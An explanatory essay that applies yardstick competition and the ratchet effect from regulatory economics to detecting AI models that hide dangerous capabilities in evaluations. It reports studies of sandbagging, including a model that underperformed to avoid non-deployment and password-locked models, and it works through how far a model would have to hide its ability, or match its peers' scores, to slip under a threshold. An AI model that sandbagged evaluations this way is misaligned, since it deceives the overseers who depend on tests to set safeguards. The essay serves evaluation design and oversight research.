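# Yardstick competition and the comparison of AI models to find concealed capability

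## Why compare AI models to find hidden abilities?

Yardstick competition is a form of regulation in which a firm's price or reward depends on the results of comparable firms rather than its own. It suits industries such as water supply, where one company serves each area and the regulator cannot see what the service really costs. A company gains nothing by padding its costs, because the regulator bases its price on other companies' costs.

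AI developers and governments have a similar problem. They test new models for dangerous abilities and tighten the rules on models that score high, so a model able to influence its own score might score low on purpose. Comparing it with other models could reveal that it did so, or remove the benefit of scoring low. The economic theory is decades old, but its application to AI models is recent, and much of it relies on analogy.

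### How test results turn into restrictions

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help someone cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. A capability threshold is a level of demonstrated ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards in place while developing it.

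OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests. For each test, the company sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to a group of OpenAI leaders, who can ask experts to test the model more deeply. If the scores are below the preset levels, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

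Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also matches capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic recommends its most ambitious measures to the whole industry but does not commit to following them on its own. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

A strong result can delay a model's development and release, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra and was pausing any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold; its predecessor,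 GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated only High. The evidence included Astra's perfect score on a benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it planned to open the strongest cyber functions to a group of testers first.

The details of these rules are changing. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework was under revision. But OpenAI still ties restrictions to results. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each new stage of a model's use and named GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back.

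Restrictions give a model a reason to score low only if its behavior tends toward something that the restrictions would block. The model need not want things as a person does. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which builds an economic theory of AI systems with hidden aims and abilities, allows "AI preferences" to be no more than shorthand for coherent behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a paper on research into AI scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without the second instruction, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied both the goal and the penalty, the result is weak evidence of how often this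 would happen unprompted.

### What counts as sandbagging

Sandbagging, or concealment, means deliberately scoring below one's true ability on an evaluation. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous capability to avoid restrictions from one that holds back effort on safety work, such as reviewing code for security flaws. Only the first case matters here. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, underperformance in testing could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions.

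A low score can have other causes, the most ordinary being weak elicitation. Elicitation is the prompting, tools or training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. A model may fail a programming task because it can't run its code, then succeed when evaluators give it better tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

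Refusal differs from concealment because the evaluator can see that the answer is missing. A model that openly declines to explain how to culture a pathogen may still know how to do it, so OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. But refusal and concealment can be hard to separate. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training which removes only explicit refusals might leave hidden underperformance behind.

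Real inability is the hardest of the three to tell from concealment. Multiple-choice tests offer one way to do it, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows from clinical psychology. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing, so someone who gets only 5 right must know many of the answers and be avoiding them. This catches only crude concealment, since a model can escape detection by aiming for 25 or for the score of a somewhat weaker model. Small models may not even underperform by avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to underperform, mostly favored certain answer positions whatever the question.

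In the laboratory, researchers can tell whether a model is hiding an ability because they build the concealment themselves. Taylor and colleagues used "password-locked" models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if the phrase raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, which proved that the ability was present. Evaluators have no such phrase for a new commercial model, so they can't use this test.

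Developers can also conceal a model's abilities. A company that stands to lose sales from a delayed release might train its model to fail dangerous-capability tests. Taylor and colleagues say that their setup, in which one team trained models to fool another, best represents this case. A dishonest developer is a firm with costs and revenues, so the economics of regulation applies to it with little adjustment. What follows mainly concerns the harder case, in which the model itself underperforms and the developer may know as little about it as the regulator does.

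The obvious remedy is better elicitation, which can work very well. In the same study, training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also raised the scores of some honest models, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. The AI Security Institute adds that outside testers often lack permission to train a model, and that demonstrating a perfect answer may be infeasible on messy, open-ended tasks. Comparing scores across models requires neither training nor perfect answers, so it is worth examining, though it provides much less direct evidence than getting a model to show the ability.

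### The ratchet effect and information rent

Economists encountered the underlying problem in Soviet factories. Suppose a plant has a target of 100 tractors and could build 120. If it builds 120, the manager earns a larger bonus this year, but the planners then raise next year's target toward 120 without a matching increase in materials. The manager may miss that target and lose the bonus, so building 100 is safer. Holding back today because a good result would bring a harder target or tighter limits later is called the ratchet effect. Linz's encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* puts the bonus at 40 to 60 percent of a manager's monthly salary and describes managers who saved materials for later or produced extra goods without reporting them.

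*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models the manager's choice as a trade-off between higher rewards now and harder targets later. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) focuses on commitment. The planner does not bind itself in advance to a rule for revising the firm's rewards, so the firm knows that whatever the planner learns this year, it will use next year.

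Rising targets do not always have this result. *The Ratchet Effect: Theory and Empirical Evidence*, a study of senior managers based on surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that targets rose after good performance, but managers who had done well tended to find the next target easier. This pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible.

An AI model that shows a dangerous ability in an evaluation faces stricter safeguards, much as a factory that has a good year gets a higher target. The usual remedy for factories is for the planner to promise to leave the target alone for a fixed period, such as five years. This works badly for AI, because a safety regulator who promised to ignore a dangerous ability would defeat the purpose of the test.

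What the factory gains by hiding has a name. Information rent is what an agent gains because the overseer cannot see its true type. Take a regulator who must keep a service running and does not know whether a firm's cost is 6 or 10 per unit. To be sure that the firm can operate, the regulator pays 10. A firm whose cost is really 6 keeps the difference of 4. The model of Freixas and colleagues gives the general form. Let *y* be the output that the planner assigns to a low-productivity firm. When the planner can offer a separate contract to each type, the high-productivity firm's rent is

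rent = *C*<sub>low</sub>(*y*) − *C*<sub>high</sub>(*y*),

where each *C* is the cost of producing *y* for a firm of that productivity. The high-productivity firm can always pass itself off as the other type, produce *y* more cheaply and pocket the saving, so the planner must leave it at least that much. The rent grows with *y*, and the planner therefore assigns low-productivity firms less output than would otherwise be best.

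By analogy, a capable model's rent is the wider access it keeps by passing for a weaker one. An overseer who distrusts all low scores may create a similar distortion by tightening the rules for every low-scoring model, including those that really are weak.

Bergemann and colleagues also assume that a capable system can pass as a weaker one, but not the reverse. In their model, the overseer runs an evaluation and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are better aligned with the overseer's aims, this works as well as if the overseer could see everything, since the systems that deserve more freedom can prove it. If more capable systems are worse aligned, they pose as weak because the overseer would otherwise give them less freedom. The overseer can then do no better than give every system the same permissions, and testing achieves nothing. This second case is the worrying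 one for AI safety, and it explains the appeal of evidence that the model under test does not control.

### Two uses of comparison

Yardstick competition supplies such evidence in a regulated industry by comparing similar firms. The economist Andrei Shleifer modeled an arrangement in 1985 in which the regulator pays each firm the average cost of the others. Suppose three similar firms can each provide the service at 6 per unit. A firm that claims a cost of 10 still receives 6, so it earns no rent, provided the other two have not inflated their costs as well.

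With AI models, comparison can serve two purposes. The first is inference, or estimating what a model can do. An overseer predicts the model's score from the scores of comparable models (its peers), from its results on other tests, or from the computing power used to train it. The shortfall is this expected score minus the observed score. OpenAI's framework already leaves room for such an estimate. When OpenAI cannot overcome sandbagging, the framework calls for a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without sandbagging. That bound has to draw on something other than the suspect score, and peer models are a natural source, though this is an interpretation of the framework's wording.

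The second purpose is to remove a model's incentive to score low, so that the overseer doesn't have to catch it hiding ability. If safeguards depend mostly on what comparable models can do, a model that hides its ability does little to loosen its own safeguards, just as a firm that pads its costs doesn't get a higher price. This works only on a model whose behavior responds to the consequences of its score. A password-locked model would keep failing under any rule, though inference from other models' scores could still detect its shortfall. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that evaluations must allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically about it, and that game theory can help in designing such evaluations.

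One number links the two purposes. The own-score weight is how far the overseer's estimate of a model's ability moves when that model's own score moves by one point. If the weight is 0.5, hiding 10 points lowers the estimate by 5. In the simplest version,

estimate = *w* × own score + (1 − *w*) × expected score,

where *w* is the own-score weight and the expected score comes entirely from other evidence.

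Suppose a model has a true ability of 80, an expected score of 80 and a threshold of 70. If the overseer puts all the weight on the model's own score (*w* = 1), the model can bring the estimate below the threshold by hiding a little more than 10 points. With a weight of 0.5, it must hide more than 20. With a weight of 0.1, it would have to hide more than 100, which is impossible because it has only 80.

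Giving little weight to the model's own score has a drawback, because that score is often the best evidence available. Suppose the estimate from its peers is 60 and the model openly scores 80. At a weight of 0.1, the combined estimate is 62, and a dangerous model passes under the threshold without hiding anything. The overseer can fix this by counting high scores in full and discounting only low ones, since ability is much harder to fake than to hide. Faking is still possible. OpenAI built a second, newer set of tests for Astra because it worried that the first had been contaminated. Even with this fix, a model whose true ability is 80 can score exactly 60, match the estimate from its peers, and pass with no visible shortfall.

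## How does yardstick competition work among regulated firms?

Regulators traditionally let a utility charge what its service cost to provide. *Yardstick competition* (Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard, 2000), a study for the Dutch government's economic research bureau, points out that this gives a company no incentive to become more efficient, because its price rises and falls with its spending. The regulator could fix a price instead, but it does not know what an efficient company would need, so it might set a price that bankrupts the company or overcharges customers for years.

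Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, avoided this guesswork by taking each firm's price from the costs of identical firms.

### Shleifer's model

*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) sets out a version of the model in which several identical firms each serve a separate market. Customers in each market buy *q*(*p*) units at price *p*. A firm can bring its unit cost down to *c* by spending a total of *R*(*c*) on better equipment or methods. The regulator doesn't know the functions *q* and *R*, but it can see each firm's final unit cost and how much the firm spent on reducing it. It can also set the firm's price and pay it a lump sum.

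The best outcome for society is the one with the largest combined gain to customers and firm:

gain = *S*(*p*) + (*p* − *c*) × *q*(*p*) − *R*(*c*).

*S*(*p*) is consumer surplus, the value customers place on the service minus what they pay for it. The gain is largest when price equals unit cost, *p* = *c*. At any higher price, some people go without the service even though they value it at more than it costs to supply.

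The firm should also cut its costs by the right amount. Lowering unit cost by a penny saves a penny on every unit sold, so the saving depends on output. The firm should keep cutting until a further reduction would cost as much as it saves:

−*R*′(*c*) = *q*(*c*).

The left side is the marginal expense, meaning the extra spending per unit of further reduction in *c*.

A regulator that knew both functions could calculate the right cost and price for itself. Shleifer's regulator reaches the same result without knowing them. It sets firm *i*'s price, *p*<sub>i</sub>, equal to the average unit cost of all the other firms, and pays firm *i* a lump sum, *T*<sub>i</sub>, equal to the other firms' average spending on cost reduction. Firm *i*'s profit is then

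profit = (*p*<sub>i</sub> − *c*<sub>i</sub>) × *q*(*p*<sub>i</sub>) + *T*<sub>i</sub> − *R*(*c*<sub>i</sub>).

Firm *i* cannot change its price, its lump sum or the quantity it sells. It controls only its own cost, *c*<sub>i</sub>, and does best by cutting it until −*R*′(*c*<sub>i</sub>) = *q*(*p*<sub>i</sub>). The other firms face the same problem. If all firms settle on the same cost *c*, each firm's price is also *c*, and the condition becomes −*R*′(*c*) = *q*(*c*), which is the condition for the socially optimal cost. Armstrong and Sappington state that this is the only symmetric equilibrium, the only case in which all firms choose the same cost and none can gain by changing its own choice alone. The lump sum covers each firm's expense exactly, so no firm earns any information rent.

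### A worked example

Suppose demand is *q*(*p*) = 12 − *p*, every firm starts with a unit cost of 10, and *R*(*c*) = (10 − *c*)². Reducing unit cost to 9 costs 1, to 8 costs 4, and to 7 costs 9. The marginal expense is 2(10 − *c*). Setting this equal to output gives 2(10 − *c*) = 12 − *c*, so *c* = 8. Each firm charges 8, sells 4 units, spends 4 on cutting its costs and receives a lump sum of 4, so its profit is zero.

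The table gives one firm's profit at different unit costs when every other firm's unit cost is 8. The firm's price is 8 and it sells 4 units whatever its own cost is.

| Unit cost | Margin on 4 units | Lump sum | Spending on cost reduction | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| 9 | −4 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 9 | −1 |

A firm whose unit cost stays at 10 loses 2 on every unit. The lump sum covers half of the total loss, leaving a loss of 4. Cutting unit cost below 8 doesn't pay either, because the last reduction costs more than it saves.

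If every firm stayed at 10, the price would be 10 and each firm would sell 2 units. Any one firm could then spend 1 to cut its cost to 9, earn 1 on each unit and make a profit of 1. If the others copied it, the price would fall to 9 and the most profitable cost would be 8.5. Each round halves the distance to 8, so no cost above 8 is stable.

Canoy and colleagues note that the incentive may change considerably if the regulator includes a firm's own costs in its average. In a group of three firms, a firm that stayed at 10 would then lose about 1.8 instead of 4, because its own costs would raise its price. A firm's share in its own yardstick corresponds to the own-score weight on an AI model's result.

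Many regulators have no public money to pay lump sums. Canoy and colleagues say that such a regulator can use average-cost pricing, in which the price must cover both the unit cost and the spending on cost reduction. In the example, the price would then be about 9.33 and the unit cost about 8.67. Customers pay more and buy less, so firms have fewer units to save on and stop cutting costs sooner.

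### Firms that differ

Shleifer's scheme also works for firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. Suppose pumping water uphill adds 1 to the unit cost of any company in a hilly region. The regulator can estimate the effect of hills from the costs of many companies and raise the hilly company's price by 1. The company's own spending still has no influence on its price, so it has as much reason to economize as before. The adjustment works only for features that the company can't change. If the regulator allowed a higher price for old pipes, a company could get that price by never replacing them.

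The scheme works badly when the regulator doesn't know about the hills. Suppose a hilly company does everything an efficient company should, spending 4 on cost reduction and lowering its unit cost from 11 to 9. It must still sell 4 units at a price of 8, so it loses 4. The firm in the table that made no effort lost the same amount, so the regulator cannot tell bad luck from idleness by looking at profit alone. A company with a natural cost advantage of 1 per unit would earn 4 through luck. Armstrong and Sappington warn that adjusting poorly for such differences can cause hardship for some firms, give others large rents, and lead to the wrong amount of cost reduction.

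The scheme also requires detailed accounts, because the regulator must separate unit costs from the spending that reduced them. Meran and von Hirschhausen (2009), in *A Modified Yardstick Competition Mechanism*, designed a version that needs only each firm's total costs, prices and output. They suspected that this need for information was one reason Shleifer's paper had inspired much theory but a "relatively modest number of practical applications".

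### What other parties' results reveal

Shleifer's basic model leaves out luck, so a firm that spends 4 always gets a unit cost of 8. In practice, results depend partly on chance, which is a separate reason to use relative performance evaluation, or judging an agent by comparing its result with its peers' results. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), treats evaluation as a problem of inference, because an employer sees a result but not the effort behind it. For example, a landowner with a poor harvest can't tell whether the tenant was idle or the rain failed. If the neighboring farms also had poor harvests, drought becomes the more likely explanation.

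A simple version splits each agent's result into three parts:

result = effort + common shock + individual luck.

A common shock, such as a drought, moves the results of all compared parties together. Subtracting the peers' average result removes the shock and makes effort easier to see. Suppose the common shock has a variance of 9 (variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average) and each agent's own luck has a variance of 3. The noise in a single result then has a variance of 12. If the employer subtracts the average result of three peers, the remaining variance is 4, of which 3 comes from the agent's own luck and 1 from the peers' averaged luck.

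Without a common shock, the same subtraction would make matters worse and raise the noise from 3 to 4. The employer should therefore subtract only a fraction of the peers' average. With *k* peers, the fraction that leaves the least noise is

variance of common shock ÷ (variance of common shock + variance of individual luck ÷ *k*).

In the example this is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or nine-tenths. It falls to zero when the parties share no shock.

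Under Holmström's informativeness principle, an additional signal of any kind improves the contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did, given the result already observed. An agent's pay can therefore fairly depend on a neighbor's harvest, even though the agent doesn't control it. The agent's own harvest already depends on the weather, and comparing it with the neighbor's helps to remove that effect. This is Holmström's reply to accountants, who have long held that a person's pay should depend only on what that person controls. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) concluded that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparing agents is useful only as a way to extract information.

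Luck also affects how strictly a regulator should apply Shleifer's rule. A firm paid entirely by the yardstick bears the full cost of its own bad luck, and an owner who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. Armstrong and Sappington report that some use of the yardstick is generally still best, but that the regulator can no longer expect the ideal outcome. Holmström adds that it may be worth letting pay reflect even a shock that affects every firm. For example, removing every effect of the oil price from oil executives' pay would distort their decisions about when and where to invest.

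### Medicare and water companies

The best-known application is in American hospitals. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, used to reimburse hospitals for their reasonable charges, and its spending grew far faster than consumer prices. *Regulation of Cost and Quality under Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 2002) describes the system that replaced reimbursement in 1983. Medicare assigns each patient to a diagnosis group and pays the hospital a flat rate for the admission, based on the nationwide average cost of treating that group. If the rate is $5,000, a hospital that spends $4,000 keeps $1,000, and one that spends $6,000 loses $1,000. Medicare adjusts the rate for local wages and for urban or rural location, observable differences of the kind Shleifer had in mind. Shleifer called Medicare's system very similar to his own.

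Each hospital's own costs count toward the national average but barely change it. As hospitals cut costs, the average falls and the rates fall with it, so taxpayers eventually receive the savings.

Tangerås cites figures showing that the average hospital stay of Medicare patients fell by a quarter between 1980 and 1985, with no sign that hospitals were discharging sicker patients. These figures can't isolate the effect of the yardstick. The period begins three years before the reform, and any flat fee would encourage shorter stays, whether or not it was based on other hospitals' costs. Comparing hospitals adds a way to set the fee and keep it in line with falling costs. In 2000 the government extended the approach to outpatients.

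In England and Wales, the water regulator, Ofwat, applies the yardstick through a price cap. Canoy and colleagues describe the British formula as RPI − X, which lets a company raise its prices by retail price inflation minus a percentage, X. If inflation is 3 percent and X is 2, prices may rise by 1 percent. Over five years, an X of 2 lowers prices by almost 10 percent after inflation. A company that cuts its costs faster than that keeps the difference until the next review. *Dynamic Yardstick Regulation* (Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, 2003) notes that British regulatory contracts typically last no more than five to seven years.

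Comparison helps the regulator to choose X. A company whose costs are well above those of similar companies can expect a more demanding cap. The regulator must decide whether to measure companies against the average or against the cheapest performer, which economists call the frontier. Suppose three companies have unit costs of 8, 9 and 13. The average is 10 and the frontier is 8. If the cheapest company's costs are low because of easy terrain or an accounting quirk, the other two can't make the savings that a frontier target requires. Oxera's *Has yardstick competition had its day?* (2005) questioned why British regulators still used frontier benchmarks when they had only a handful of companies to compare and more cautious methods were available.

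The number of companies also matters when the yardstick is an average. In a group of three, if one company's costs are wrong by 2, each of the others' yardsticks shifts by 1. In a group of eleven, each shifts by only 0.2. Medicare's yardstick is much steadier than Ofwat's because Medicare covers far more hospitals than Ofwat does water companies.

### Does the yardstick discourage investment?

Sobel (1999), in *A Reexamination of Yardstick Competition*, argued that the scheme may be useless in some conditions and harmful in others. It doesn't help a regulator that can make lump-sum payments at no cost to society and does not care who ends up with the money. In the worked example, a regulator that knew the demand curve could offer a single firm the entire consumer surplus as a reward. The firm would then choose a price of 8 and a unit cost of 8, because it would receive the whole social gain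 of 4. Yardstick competition also produces a total gain of 4, but the gain goes to the public.

Few regulators are so indifferent. Taxes also discourage some useful activity, so raising a dollar costs society more than a dollar. Armstrong and Sappington cite an estimate of about $1.30 in developed countries and well over $2 in less developed ones. At $1.30, letting a firm keep a tax-funded rent of 4 wastes 1.2. This part of Sobel's objection shows that yardsticks have no value in a special case, but they still serve their usual purpose in others.

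Yardstick competition does more damage when it discourages investment. Suppose a firm spends 4 to bring its unit cost down to 8, and the regulator sets the terms only afterwards. The regulator can infer from costs at similar firms that this firm's cost is now about 8. It can then set the price at 8 and pay no lump sum, and the firm will keep operating because the money is already spent. The firm loses the 4 it invested, so if it foresees this, it will not invest. A regulator without a yardstick would be less sure of the firm's cost and would have to leave it some rent, which could pay for the investment. Sobel therefore found that it may be best to limit the regulator's information.

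The order of events matters here. In Shleifer's scheme, the regulator announces the rule before firms spend anything, and the lump sum repays an efficient firm in full. Faure-Grimaud and Reiche, whose own model deals with firms that face the regulator repeatedly, interpret Sobel's result to mean that yardsticks can achieve the ideal outcome if the regulator commits before firms invest. That is convincing in theory, but it makes the scheme depend on a promise that the regulator will later be tempted to break.

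Commitment does not protect investments that also help other firms. If one water company pays to develop a better leak detector and every other company copies it, the others' costs fall, which lowers the price the first company can charge. Armstrong and Sappington point out that such a firm is not fully rewarded for its contribution and may even lose by it. An industry that relies on shared research would need to fund it in some other way.

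### Does quality suffer?

A hospital can lower its costs by treating patients more efficiently or by treating them worse, for example by sending them home too early. Yardstick competition rewards both equally. In *Yardstick Competition when Quality is Endogenous*, Koehler (2006) built a hospital model in which Shleifer's scheme drives quality to zero. Average-cost pricing generally did better in the model, though not perfectly.

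The worked example suggests a reason. Under Shleifer's rule the price equals the unit cost, so a hospital makes no profit on an additional patient and gains nothing by improving quality to attract one. Under average-cost pricing the price is 9.33 and the unit cost 8.67, so each additional patient adds 0.67 in profit. Medicare's flat rate can have a similar effect. Tangerås notes that a hospital earns the fee for every patient it admits and so has some reason to invest in a good reputation. This incentive is weaker when patients are less able to judge quality or choose between hospitals.

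For Medicare, Tangerås quotes a 1991 survey that found little direct, generalizable evidence of harm to quality. This is only slightly reassuring, because the worry is about quality that is hard to measure. In addition to reputation, Medicare relied on review organizations, which checked whether admissions and lengths of stay were appropriate. British water regulation likewise needed separate rules on quality, according to Canoy and colleagues. They also report that funding British universities by research output increased competition in research but threatened to draw effort away from teaching, which the formula did not count.

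A regulator can also include quality in the yardstick. Tangerås models two hospitals whose productivity depends partly on factors common to both. The regulator sees each hospital's total cost and demand, along with an imperfect signal of quality, such as patients' assessments or records of injuries. Comparing the hospitals reduces the rent that the regulator must leave them. Without a comparison, the regulator would limit this rent by holding down both quality and cost-cutting effort, so the yardstick allows more of both. This result depends on the quality signal, because comparing costs more precisely will not reveal quality if the regulator can't see it at all.

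### Conditions for the scheme

Canoy and colleagues list comparable agents and verifiable output among the necessary conditions for yardstick competition. The other conditions below follow from the assumptions of Shleifer's model and from the dispute over investment.

1. The parties are comparable. The same factors drive their results, or the regulator can measure the differences and adjust for them using features that the parties cannot alter.
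2. Each party acts independently. Firms that agreed to keep their costs high would raise the average for one another.
3. The regulator can verify the results. This includes any aspect of quality that a party could sacrifice to improve its position, and the classification of cases: a hospital that could place patients in a costlier diagnosis group would earn more without treating anyone differently.
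4. The reward matters to the party that receives it. A private firm responds to profit, but a public agency may not. A regulator that can't change the agency's budget, its salaries or its management can do little more than publish the comparison.
5. The regulator commits itself to the rule before the parties act. It must let an efficient firm keep what the rule promised, and it must let an inefficient one bear its loss, even when that firm supplies a city's water.

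## Does comparison with peers weaken the ratchet effect?

Commitment is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Real regulators review the same firms every few years, and they can't credibly promise to ignore what they learn, because they could lower prices for customers by breaking that promise. Regulated firms therefore face the same ratchet effect as Soviet factories.

The higher the own-score weight, the more a good result costs later. Suppose a manager earns $1 for every unit above target, and the planner sets next year's target equal to its estimate of what the plant can produce. If the own-score weight is 0.5, an extra unit this year earns the manager $1 now but raises next year's target by half a unit, which costs the manager 50 cents. If the higher target lasts two years, it cancels the full $1. Evidence from other plants could reduce this loss by lowering the weight, but it can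 also raise the weight.

### What the peers have in common

Meyer and Vickers (1997), in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*, studied agents whose results today influence how they are treated later. They found that comparing these agents with one another can improve or worsen their longer-run incentives, depending on what their results have in common.

A calculation with two plants, A and B, illustrates why. Each plant's result is its ability plus a temporary shock:

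result = ability + shock.

Ability carries over to next year and the shock does not, so the planner wants to estimate ability alone. All quantities are differences from what the planner expected beforehand. If the planner sees only A's result, the best weight to put on it is

variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of shock).

If both variances equal 1, the weight is 0.5. When A produces 10 units more than expected, the planner attributes 5 to ability and 5 to luck.

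Now the planner also sees B's result. Let the plants' abilities have correlation *r* and their shocks correlation *s*. Each result has a variance of 2, and the two results have a covariance of *r* + *s*, so the planner can predict part of A's result from B's. The unpredictable part is A's surprise:

surprise = A's result − ((*r* + *s*) ÷ 2) × B's result.

A can influence the planner's estimate only through this surprise. The own-score weight, *w*, is therefore the covariance of A's ability with the surprise, divided by the variance of the surprise:

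*w* = (1 − *r*(*r* + *s*) ÷ 2) ÷ (2 − (*r* + *s*)² ÷ 2) = (2 − *r*(*r* + *s*)) ÷ (4 − (*r* + *s*)²).

Subtracting the weight without a peer gives

*w* − 0.5 = (*s*² − *r*²) ÷ (2 × (4 − (*r* + *s*)²)).

When neither correlation is negative, the peer's result lowers the own-score weight if *r* exceeds *s* and raises it if *s* exceeds *r*, even when the two variances differ. The table shows examples, including the weight when the planner can see very many peers with the same correlations.

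| What the plants share | *r* | *s* | Own-score weight, one peer | Own-score weight, many peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ability | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Shocks | 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Both equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If plants A and B have the same design, they are likely to have similar abilities. When B does well, the planner expects A to do well too, so A's own result adds less to what the planner already believes. If the plants have different designs but use the same unreliable power grid, they share shocks instead. When B does badly, the planner suspects a power cut and allows for it in judging A. This makes A's result better evidence of A's ability, and the planner relies on it more.

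The figures are illustrative and do not come from Meyer and Vickers, but they agree with the paper's conclusion that comparison with peers can weaken or strengthen the ratchet effect. They also show that a single peer may weaken it only slightly. Even with abilities correlated at 0.8, a manager whose higher target lasts one year keeps only 60 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 50 cents without the peer.

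The calculation complicates the usual case for relative performance evaluation. Comparison reduces the risk in this year's pay most when a common shock is large, as the example of the drought and the neighboring farms showed. If the shock is also temporary, comparison worsens the ratchet effect. Meyer and Vickers found that the effect on longer-run incentives can matter more for efficiency than the reduction in risk.

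Yildirim (2024), in *Collective vs. Relative Performance Evaluation with Career Concerns*, argues that comparison can discourage effort when people want to look able, for instance to win a promotion, because it filters out the talents that colleagues share and are trying to demonstrate. Under a ratchet, agents want to look less able than they are, so the same filtering encourages effort.

The calculation suggests that comparing AI models works best when their abilities rise together with scale, meaning the amount of computing power and data used in training. An evaluator who knows what similar models can do then learns less from any one model's score, so hiding ability has less effect. If every test run shares a fault, such as a broken programming tool that lowers all the scores, peer models' scores help the evaluator correct for it. But the correction also makes each model's own score more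 informative, so hiding ability has more effect. With the weights in the table, hiding 10 points would lower the estimate by 6 instead of 5. This is an inference from the statistics, not a finding about AI models.

### Evidence from an employment agency

Casas-Arce, Holzhacker and colleagues (2018), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and the Ratchet Effect*, tested the idea on 354 local units of a European government agency that helps the long-term unemployed find work. According to *Year-end slacker or year-round performer* (2018), an account from the W. P. Carey School of Business, where two of the researchers work, the agency judged managers mainly by how much they reduced welfare payments. It sorted the units into 12 groups by economic conditions, and managers could see how they ranked within their group.

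The researchers measured how closely each unit's results moved with those of the rest of its group. When the results moved closely together, the agency based new targets more on the peers' past results and less on the unit's own. Managers in these groups kept up their performance through the fourth quarter. Managers in poorly matched groups tended to slacken at the end of the year once they had met their targets, as the ratchet effect predicts.

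This seems to contradict the calculation above, because the study defines a good peer group as one whose results are informative about common shocks. The likely explanation is that these shocks last into the next year. A power cut is over by then, but a recession may still make it harder for every unit to find people jobs. A lasting shock therefore works like shared ability when next year's target is set, and lowers the own-score weight. The agency seems to have treated economic conditions this way. W. P. Carey School of Business reports that it set tougher targets for 2008 after its units did well in 2007, and easier ones for 2010 after they struggled in 2009. Its targets were still often inaccurate because the economy kept changing.

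The study provides the most direct evidence that peer-based targets reduce holding back, but the researchers did not randomly assign units to well-matched and poorly matched groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers also had to infer effort from the timing of results. The ratchet effect is hard to measure in general. *The Ratchet Effect*, the study of senior managers' targets described earlier, uses a theoretical model to show that tests in previous research can indicate a ratchet effect where none exists. Two of its authors had also worked on the employment-agency study.

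### Evidence from a travel company

*Ratcheting Effect and the Role of Relative Target Setting* (Aranda, Arellano and Davila, 2013) shows in more detail how supervisors combine the two kinds of evidence. It follows 376 branches of a large European travel company from 2002 to 2006. The branches sold the same products, and bonuses made up 10 to 20 percent of an employee's salary. Regional directors set each branch's sales target by judgment, not by formula, and told the researchers that they took other branches in the region into account.

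Before accounting for peers, the researchers found that a branch that beat its target by 10 percent could expect its next target to be 9.6 percentage points higher than if it had met the old one. A branch that missed by 10 percent could expect a reduction of only 3.3 points. Beating a target therefore raised the next one about three times as much as missing it by the same margin lowered it.

The researchers then added a measure of how each branch's old target compared with the actual sales per employee of the average branch in its region. A branch whose old target was 10 percent above that average received a new target about 5 points lower than that of a branch whose old target matched the average. Adding this measure reduced the effect of beating the old target by 10 percent from 9.6 points to 7.3, but barely changed the effect of missing it. Part of the apparent response to a branch's own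 success was therefore a response to how its target compared with its peers' sales.

Directors also interpreted success differently depending on that position. When a branch beat an easy target, they raised the next one sharply, perhaps because the branch seemed to be catching up with its neighbors and would probably keep its gains. They reacted less when a branch beat a demanding target. Aranda and colleagues suggest that such a branch was more likely to have been lucky or to have made an effort it could not sustain.

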